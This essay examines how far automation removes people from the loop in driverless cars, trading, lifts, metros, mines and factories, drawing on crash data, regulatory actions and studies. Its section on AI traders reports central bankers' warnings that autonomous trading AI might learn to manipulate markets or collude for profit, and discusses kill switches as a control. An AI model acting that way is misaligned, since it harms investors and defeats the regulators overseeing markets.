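In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury decided in August 2025 that the driver was two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.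 Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury put some of the blame on the car maker but most of it on the supervising driver. That gives car makers a reason to stay at level 2. If a car is supposed to drive itself while its owner reads, the maker can't share the damages with an inattentive driver.

A single $243 million verdict is also small for a company of Tesla's size. It comes to about $120 for each of the about two million American cars that Tesla recalled in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. It would take many such verdicts to make Tesla withdraw the system or to make full autonomy look like the safer legal choice.

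### The car that may ask for help

At level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals, so the time this takes is critical to safety. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 people resumed control at 70 mph. When they had been busy with another task, the typical driver took about six seconds and the slowest took 21, long enough for the car to travel 650 metres. These drivers were under no time pressure, and people respond faster in emergencies. But when Christian Gold and colleagues cut the warning from seven seconds to five in a 2013 experiment, drivers reacted sooner but drove worse.

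Drivers who take back the wheel don't regain full control of the car immediately. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. Bainbridge had described the same unsteadiness in plant operators who were out of practice.

International rules for level 3 give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop itself. A car that can drive safely on its own for that long needs much of what a driverless car needs, including backup brakes and steering, and its maker takes on more of the liability. The buyer gets little in return. Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year for its Drive Pilot system, which worked only on certain freeways at up to 40 mph. A driver who used it for ten minutes on each of 220 working days would pay about $68 per hour of use.

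Few people wanted level 3 systems. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its system in 2025. In early 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, and BMW left its own level 3 system out of the revised 7 Series. Both companies turned to more capable level 2 systems. Some carmakers are still pursuing level 3. China approved two level 3 models in December 2025, and General Motors and Ford have announced systems for 2028 that would let drivers look away. But as of July 2026, level 3 cars were still "very rare", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

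### Why Google gave up on sharing the wheel

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, considered selling driver assistance first. In the early 2010s it lent prototypes to employees for freeway commutes. The employees had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. The recordings showed people putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that such drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The project dropped driver assistance and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger's help.

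Other companies knew about the problem and sold driver assistance anyway, so the experiment didn't force Google's choice. Google had no car business to protect and could afford to wait years for revenue. It also ended up in the taxi business, where driver assistance is worth very little.

A taxi company pays its driver by the hour, whether she steers or only watches the car drive. Suppose a taxi averages 15 miles an hour over a shift and the driver costs $24 an hour, or $1.60 a mile. An ordinary car costs $36,000 and a self-driving one $150,000, and each lasts 300,000 miles. These prices are invented, but the remote staff costs are based on Waymo's staffing figures from February 2026 and the same $24 hourly wage.

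| Cost per mile | Ordinary taxi | Self-driving, with a driver on board | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $0.12 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Energy, insurance, repairs, cleaning | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Driver | $1.60 | $1.60 | none |
| Remote staff | none | none | $0.07 |
| Total | $2.12 | $2.60 | $1.07 |

A taxi company that keeps a driver in a self-driving car pays for the technology and saves nothing. Even if the software did 99% of the driving, the total cost would still be $2.60. Taxi companies put paid drivers in self-driving cars only while testing them.

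The table excludes the cost of developing the software. If that cost were $2 billion a year, a driverless company saving $1.05 a mile would need to drive about 1.9 billion miles a year to have lower total costs than an ordinary taxi firm. That is roughly nine times Waymo's annual rate in February, so a company that has removed its drivers still has a strong reason to expand fast.

### The people who help from a distance

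Driverless taxis still get help from people. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February. Its 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That works out to about one assistant for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride.

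Waymo told Congress that its remote assistance workers had never driven its cars on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training. By this account, Waymo has reversed the roles in driver assistance, with the car making the decisions and a person advising it.

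Outsiders know little about how often driverless cars request help from remote operators. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports the engineer Missy Cummings's argument that a safety record means little without information about "human babysitting". Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about this help, then called on NHTSA to investigate and announced that he was working on a law to restrict the use of remote operators.

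Staffing matters most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymos stopped where they were, blocking junctions. Human taxi drivers would have dealt with the dark lights on their own. If a thousand driverless cars each needed a minute from one of 70 assistants, the last would wait about 14 minutes.

Even with one remote assistant for every two moving cars, the driverless taxi in the table would cost $1.80 a mile, still less than the ordinary taxi. Competition therefore gives Waymo a much stronger reason to remove the driver than to eliminate its remote staff.

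### How safe are Waymo's cars?

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. According to its own analysis, its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

For this comparison, Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to NHTSA and divides them by its mileage. The human figure comes from police records in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

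An independent IIHS study reached a similar result with older data. IIHS examined reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its rate of reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied, and it couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their mileage.

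Zipper's article came out before that study, and some of its criticisms still apply. The engineer Phil Koopman pointed out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Koopman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies keep changing the software, and a good record with one version doesn't guarantee that the next will be as safe.

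Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the time of Zipper's article, the cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they hadn't directly caused either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, noted that this was a higher rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate there would have been 1.6 deaths over that distance, so two is not unusual. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles. At its February pace, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years.

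The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. It is much weaker for freeways, because the figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison exclude freeway driving.

### California closes the freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

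The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The November incidents suggest that the repair wasn't enough. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The company voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, its second such pause of the year, but kept running on city streets.

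If one Waymo blunders into a construction site, every car with the same software may do it too, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers. Regulators therefore have a reason to act on a Waymo's mistake before anyone is hurt. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars fail are routine for people. For example, Zipper reported that Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. A company can therefore lose access to a road even if its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

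Waymo will continue testing on freeways, but with trained specialists back in the car, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). By the table's figures, carrying paying passengers that way would cost more than running an ordinary taxi, so Waymo has a strong reason to treat it as temporary.

### Cruise, Tesla, China and the lorries

Attempts to remove the driver can go badly, as they did at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled to the kerb. Cruise paid her a settlement of roughly $10 million, and regulators fined it for not being fully truthful about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10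 billion, and moved Cruise's technology into its driver assistance programme.

Competition helped cause General Motors' retreat from full autonomy to assistance, which the company blamed on the cost of expanding in an increasingly crowded market. Its withdrawal left more of the market for Waymo's driverless taxis and didn't bring back human drivers.

Tesla is trying to move from driver assistance to full autonomy. Its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software is a level 2 system that owners have to supervise. In June 2025 it began a taxi service in Austin using similar software, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it started offering some rides without the employee. Tesla relies on cameras and leaves out the laser sensors that Waymo uses, so its cars are much cheaper to build. Too little data was available in early 2026 to judge their safety,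 but if they prove safe, the same hardware could let private owners stop supervising. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would let owners text at the wheel in some traffic, although that is illegal in most states.

Chinese companies have also cut the price of the car. Baidu was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, and its latest model costs about $28,000 to build. A cheaper car matters more where wages are low. Low wages can delay full autonomy, but they can't prevent it if the cars become cheap as well. If drivers and remote staff cost $5 an hour, the ordinary taxi in the table would cost about 85 cents a mile. A driverless taxi would cost $1.01 a mile if the car cost $150,000, and 61 cents if it cost the same as Baidu's.

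In freight, driverless vehicles have the further advantage of not needing sleep. American rules let a lorry driver drive for 11 hours before taking ten hours off. A 1,000-mile trip at 65 mph therefore takes one driver about 25 hours, while a driverless lorry could do it in about 15. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked it to. Aurora said the observer wasn't needed for safety, and no law required one. A cautious supplier can therefore keep a person on board even when the operator wants to save the wages. Lorries with empty cabs typically rely on what Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls "a small army of human overseers".

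### Will private drivers keep watching the road?

The owner of a private car supervises its driver-assistance system for free because she is making the trip anyway. A car maker that leaves her in charge saves the cost of full autonomy, and she takes most of the blame for a crash. The same Level 2 technology can therefore be profitable in private cars but of little use to a taxi firm, which would still have to pay a driver.

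A driver who supervises a level 2 car gives up her time. Suppose that a car which never needed supervision cost $60,000 more, lasted 12 years and needed $300 a year of remote help. If she drives for 300 hours a year, she would pay almost $18 for each hour she no longer had to supervise the car. Few commuters would pay that. If the extra price fell to $10,000, each hour would cost less than $4, and many commuters probably would pay it.

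That makes level 2 look less like a stable equilibrium than a temporary stage until the technology gets cheaper. Waymo has shown that cars can drive themselves, but only in areas it has prepared, with depots, cleaners and remote staff. Nobody has yet shown that a car maker can sell private owners a driverless car that works anywhere. The fact that people still drive private cars is therefore weak evidence that assistance and full autonomy will coexist permanently. Level 3 failed in Europe and America because buyers saw little value in a car they might have to take over at ten seconds' notice, which suggests that private cars may skip that level if they become driverless.

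Some owners will keep driving because they enjoy it, and others because the software can't handle the snow or poor roads where they live. The average American car is nearly 13 years old, so even if every new car drove itself from tomorrow, people would still be supervising or driving millions of older ones in the 2040s. Any shift to self-driving cars will therefore appear in new-car sales long before it is visible in traffic.

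## Financial trading: from floor traders to algorithms

If people are too slow to stay in the loop in any industry, it should be in financial markets, where a share trader who reacts a thousandth of a second after a rival may already have lost money. Trading firms have also been freer than airlines to decide how much to automate based on their own costs, because American and European rules don't generally require a person to approve each order.

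### What happens to an order

In the 1960s, an investor who wanted 500 shares of a company on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) phoned a broker, whose office passed the order to a clerk at the edge of the trading floor. A floor broker carried it to the post where members traded that company's shares and asked for a price. Other brokers there answered by voice and gesture. If nobody made a good offer, the specialist, a dealer responsible for that stock, could sell from his own holdings. The process could take minutes. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that social relations mattered too.

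Today the investor enters an order in a phone app, and usually nobody looks at it after that. The broker's software decides where to send the order and may split it into smaller ones. At the exchange, a computer matches it with the best-priced order on the other side, or with the oldest if several share the best price.

Algorithms also took over from human market makers, the dealers who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Market makers earn the difference, called the spread. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast computers, did this work on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

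Suppose a human market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell at $10.02. Buying and then selling 1,000 shares earns her $20. Then news makes the share worth $10.08. If a faster trader buys 1,000 shares at her old price before she can change it, she loses $60, as much as she earns from three rounds of ordinary trading. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, so she would nearly always be too late. A firm that made its software wait for a person's approval would have the same problem.

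### How much of the trading algorithms do

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) now calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception", in *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Exact figures are harder to find, especially for equities. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading at just over half of American share volume. In May 2013, it made up between 24% and 43% of trading by value in 100 European shares, depending on the method, according to an ESMA study reported by the law firm CMS (2014). Algorithms' total share is higher because pension funds and other slower investors also use them to split up large orders.

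In April 2025, 59% of currency trading was electronic, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). This includes trades in which a person clicked on a price, so the algorithmic share could be much lower. The electronic share had hardly changed since the previous survey three years earlier.

Corporate bond trading has changed fastest. On the MarketAxess platform, algorithms' share of trading in high-grade American bonds rose from less than 10% in August 2020 to more than 40% in August 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Robots Step In More Than Ever When Credit Traders Go on Vacation* (2025). On a rival platform, Tradeweb, algorithms account for about 54% of high-grade volume traded through electronic requests for quotes, according to Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026). Full autonomy is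 rarer. The research firm Coalition Greenwich found that only 8% of investors' corporate bond trading in Europe involved no human intervention.

### Why people kept the bonds and the big trades

A company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Many bonds don't trade for days, so there may be no recent price for an algorithm to use. A dealer who remembers which insurer bought a similar bond last month has useful information that isn't in any database.

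The larger the order, the more a seller risks by showing it to the whole market. An investor that openly offers $50 million of a bond will probably push the price down before it sells any. A fall of half a percent would cost it $250,000, far more than phoning a few dealers it trusts. Currency traders still use the phone for similar reasons. The Bank for International Settlements found that phone trading lets them make larger trades with less effect on the price, or agree special terms.

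But software is taking over this work too. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports that about 35% of high-grade bond trades of $5 million or more now go through electronic requests for quotes or portfolio trades, in which an investor sells many bonds as a package, up from 7% a little less than a decade ago. A fund manager told Treasury & Risk that one such sale would once have taken days of haggling with several dealers. Human traders lasted longer in bonds mainly because the data was poor, and their share has fallen as electronic trading has produced more data.

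### Why nobody can leave the race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, the fastest trader could profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one. Between 2005 and 2011, the time such an opportunity typically lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The profit from each one hardly changed, so firms were spending more on speed to make the same money.

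Suppose two equally fast firms share $20 million a year from these trades, and a faster connection costs $6 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $14 million, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, each keeps $4 million instead of $10 million. Each firm therefore earns more by buying the connection, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if they agreed not to buy it.

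Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured races to trade first in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used messages sent to an exchange, which include failed attempts to trade, so they could identify the losers as well as the winners. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. A race typically lasted five to ten millionths of a second, at least 25,000 times faster than a person's reaction. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

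These races cost an investor about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, which adds up to roughly $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

Investors were not necessarily better off with human market makers. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the NYSE's 2003 introduction of automatic price quotes, which reached different shares at different times. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, and made quotes more informative. Their data predates the fastest speed races. Algorithms can make trading cheaper than it was with people and still leave investors paying more than they would in a market without a speed race.

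Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to stop the race by collecting orders and matching them together at intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Being a millionth of a second faster would then rarely matter. Major exchanges had not adopted the idea, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Even if they did, firms would save money on cables but wouldn't bring people back, because a tenth of a second is still too short for anybody to approve an order.

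### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. According to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the futures regulator, the firm had set the algorithm to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

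American share indices were already down more than 4% that day, and they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. A person had approved the original sale of 75,000 contracts, but that single approval gave no protection against the speed of the selling.

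Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had people watching when its software failed on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what happened. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to exchanges but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old switch, which turned that program back on. A counter should have stopped the program once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program.

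In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 orders from Knight's customers into four million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

The supervisors had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up, but the monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those as well. Bainbridge would have predicted this of people who must diagnose a fault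 while an unfamiliar process runs out of control.

The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when it was exceeded. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic block could therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss, while even an alert supervisor would have reacted more slowly because of the time needed to read the screen.

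### Limits instead of approvals

Regulators responded to these dangers by requiring automatic limits. The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. Brokers must have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight was already subject to the rule when its software failed, and it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was far larger and gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

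European rules that took effect in 2018 are more detailed. Firms must test their algorithms before using them and after any material change, and must have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must limit the price, value and number of orders. If a strategy repeats itself too many times, they must switch it off and keep it off until a member of staff turns it back on. ESMA also expects firms to check that the small orders split from a customer's order don't add up to more than the original, a check Knight lacked.

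Some trading rules limit what human traders can do. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order but relied too heavily on the trader's approval for the rest, which he could submit by dismissing a pop-up with hundreds of warnings. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled what remained, and Nordic share prices briefly crashed. ESMA's 2026 guidance distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override alone.

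Exchanges have limits of their own, called circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. They also pause trading in individual stocks whose prices move too far too fast. The pauses give people time to think, but when trading resumes, the algorithms start trading again without human approval.

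Under these rules, people control the system without approving each order. They write and test the code, set the limits and decide whether to restart after a failure. ESMA notes that at some firms a trader still has to authorise orders that an algorithm has prepared, so human approval is possible where speed matters less.

### When the New York floor closed

The NYSE kept some floor traders long after most exchanges had gone fully electronic. On 23 March 2020 it closed the floor because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025) compared the change in shares that lost their floor traders with the change in other shares over the same period. This helps separate the effect of the closure from the turmoil of the pandemic, which hit both groups.

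When the floor traders left, spreads widened and prices became less accurate. Pricing errors rose modestly, by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots*. The floor reopened in two stages, and Ringgenberg and colleagues concluded from the differences between them that people who meet in person pass on information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give floor brokers some freedom in carrying out an order, which improves the result.

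Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found nearly the opposite in the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day. Most traders must place their auction orders by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers can enter or change theirs until seconds before 4:00, and other investors don't see those orders until 3:55. With the floor shut, the gap between the exchange's indicated price at 3:55 and the final price shrank by about 31% relative to the Nasdaq exchange, which has no floor. This improvement disappeared entirely when the floor reopened in May.

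The two studies can both be right, since they measured mostly different things. Hu and Murphy suggest that the brokers' privileges in the auction may help pay for the service that floor firms provide during the rest of the day. But they also give a less flattering reason for the floor's survival, estimating that fees for the brokers' special orders brought the NYSE an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. The floor is therefore evidence that a business will keep people even when it could replace them, but some of their value comes from an advantage the exchange's own rules give them.

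### AI that chooses its own trades

Most trading algorithms carry out strategies that people designed, but regulators now worry about AI systems that devise their own. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined such systems in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). *Autonomous AI could crash trading markets* summarizes the committee's warning that they might learn to manipulate markets, or even cause a crisis, because doing so was profitable. Committee member Jonathan Hall has since warned that AI traders might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

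Similar systems might also all make the same mistake. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised this concern in a November 2026 speech about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The Bank of England gave a similar warning the same month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

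Limits on each firm don't solve this problem. If a hundred firms may each sell $20 million of shares a minute and their models all sell at once, the market has to absorb $2 billion of sales in a minute, even though no firm has broken its limit. Switching the systems off could make things worse, because a market maker that stops trading can't buy what others are selling. Bond algorithms used to withdraw like this under stress, though there were signs in April 2025 that they were learning to keep trading, according to Bloomberg's *Bond Trading Bots, Getting Smarter, Power Through Market Unrest* (2025).

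Even so, regulators aren't proposing to bring back human approval. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that having a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Bank is instead studying kill switches for AI, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). The EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk, so its requirement for human oversight doesn't apply.

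*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders think AI agents are a long way from replacing them because agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable. Traders have an interest in saying so, but the slow decline of phone trading in bonds gives their view some support.

### Is trading a guide to other work?

For ordinary share orders, trading supports the prediction of steady market pressure toward autonomy about as well as any industry could. The technology worked, the law allowed it, and firms removed people from individual decisions. The number of traders fell too. In 2017, Goldman Sachs executive Marty Chavez said the bank's New York share-trading desk had shrunk from 600 traders in 2000 to two, with about 200 engineers supporting the software. After each of two major trading failures, regulators chose automatic limits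 rather than requiring human approval.

The evidence for a stable equilibrium is weaker. The electronic share of currency trading stayed level for three years, but that is a short time, and the Bank for International Settlements expects more electronic trading in some currency contracts. Bond trading seemed likely to stay with humans until the data improved. The NYSE floor has lasted longer, partly because of its privileges.

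However, few other jobs reward speed as much as trading does, and refund handling is not one of them. A market maker also earns too little on each trade to pay someone $2 to check it. The closest parallel is probably online advertising, where software bids for space on a web page while the page loads.

Trading firms also learn quickly whether their software works. They know the price of each trade immediately and can often tell within seconds or minutes whether it made money, so a firm can test a new algorithm with small sums and stop using it if it loses money. A hospital may wait years to find out whether an AI's diagnosis was right.

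Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost of its mistake, so firms like it had reason to pay for good controls before regulators checked them. By contrast, an employer that wrongly rejects a job applicant may never lose money from the error.

Trading is a better guide to other kinds of work when people can put numbers on the worst outcomes. A trading firm can cap its losses at $2 million, and the refund shop can cap each payment at $50 and the day's total at $5,000. But a law firm can't set a similar limit to stop an AI from misunderstanding what a client wants.

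## Factories, mines, ports and lifts

Machines that do physical work have to cope with rain, worn parts and passengers who hold the door, while trading software handles only messages and prices. Some firms have removed people from physical work completely. Others spent billions on robots and then gave part of the work back to people. Most container ports have never automated their heavy equipment.

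### The lift operator

The economist James Bessen traced what happened to the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Automation had eliminated only one of them, the lift operator, according to Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Another 32 disappeared because demand fell, and five because their technology became obsolete, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

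Henn (2015), in a radio report for NPR, dates the automatic lift to about 1900 and says the public needed more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. People would step in, see no operator and walk out. Manufacturers tried to calm them with a recorded voice and a big red stop button.

Fear only partly explains why lift operators survived. The earliest push-button lifts generally answered one call at a time, which suited a small block of flats but not an office tower at rush hour. The lift historian Lee Gray writes in *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that engineers at the manufacturer Otis completed one of the first automatic traffic control systems in early 1925. An engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. He probably means the first in a large commercial building, since passengers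 had long operated smaller lifts themselves. Until these advances, operators still had essential work to do, so their survival is poor evidence that partial automation is a stable equilibrium.

Building owners automated their lifts quickly once the technology was ready. The number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president's estimate reported on the history blog Realtime1960s. Owners could easily see the savings. If, for example, a lift needed two operators at $2,500 a year each, a $25,000 conversion would have paid for itself in five years.

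Owners also remembered the 1945 lift operators' strike, which kept 1.5 million New York office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes, according to Gizmodo. The strike brought the city to a halt for a few days, but operators had no way to prevent landlords from switching to automatic lifts.

### Metros with and without drivers

Like a lift, a metro train runs on a closed track and stops at the same places every time. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018, the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities.

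Between 2007 and 2012, the Paris metro's operator converted Line 1, which dates from 1900, to driverless trains. The work included platform doors and new signalling, and the whole project cost about €600 million. The operator promised not to lay off any drivers, and it moved them to other lines or into supervision. Line 1 now usually keeps running when the city's metro drivers strike.

London has kept drivers on the Underground, even though Victoria line trains have driven themselves between stations since 1968. A person in the cab handles the doors and presses the buttons to depart. Transport for London estimated in a paper leaked in 2020 that driverless Underground trains would cost about £7 billion and be poor value for money. Much of the expense would come from refitting old stations and replacing trains and signals early. A city that builds a new line can design it for driverless trains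 from the start.

The Victoria line is one of the better examples of lasting partial automation. Its drivers have kept a small part of the job for more than half a century, although other cities showed long ago that trains could run without drivers. Drivers' unions oppose driverless trains, but the cost of refitting would deter the operator even if they didn't.

### Driverless trucks in the Pilbara

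In the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, mining companies use driverless trucks to carry iron ore out of open pits. Rio Tinto began trials in 2008 and by early 2018 had about 80 driverless trucks, a fifth of its fleet there. It reported that in 2017 each had worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, or nearly two extra hours a day, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Its rival Fortescue, which started in 2012, went on to run more than 180 driverless trucks and reported a 30% productivity gain. Both companies have an interest in reporting good results, but both kept buying the trucks.

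The driverless trucks don't stop for meals or shift changes, and drivers are expensive because companies fly them in and house them. If a truck that runs day and night needs four drivers at A$150,000 a year each, removing them saves A$600,000 a year, not counting the value of any extra ore the truck carries.

Unlike a lorry on a public road, the mine truck also works in an environment that its operator controls. Engineers map the roads, keep the public out and put a tracking device in every staffed vehicle that enters the area.

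The trucks drive fully autonomously, but people still run much of the rest of the operation. Rio Tinto opened a control centre in Perth in 2010, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines. Controllers there, some of them retrained drivers, assign work to the trucks and deal with stoppages. At the pit, people operate most of the excavators that fill the trucks, and technicians repair the fleet.

Rio Tinto also automated the railway that takes the ore to port. The project cost US$940 million, against an original budget of $518 million, and made its first driverless delivery in 2018, several years late. Even in nearly ideal conditions, automation can take a decade and cost almost twice as much as planned.

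### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors (GM) struggled to automate car production in the 1980s, although car factories seem equally suited to automation, since they are closed to the public and make the same product thousands of times. Early in the decade, GM planned to install about 14,000 robots by 1990. At its showcase plant in Hamtramck, Michigan, which opened in 1985, journalists described robots that sprayed paint on one another and a line that stood still while technicians looked for faults. A GM executive pointed out in 1986 that the company could buy Toyota and Nissan for the roughly $35 billion it planned to invest over the next few years.

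GM had a cheaper alternative in California, where it had reopened an old factory with Toyota in 1984. The joint venture employed many of the plant's former workers and used modest automation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it needed 19 hours of labour for a set of assembly tasks that took 31 hours at a conventional GM plant. The comparison showed that better organisation could save a great deal of labour without Hamtramck's robots, though it didn't measure what those robots achieved.

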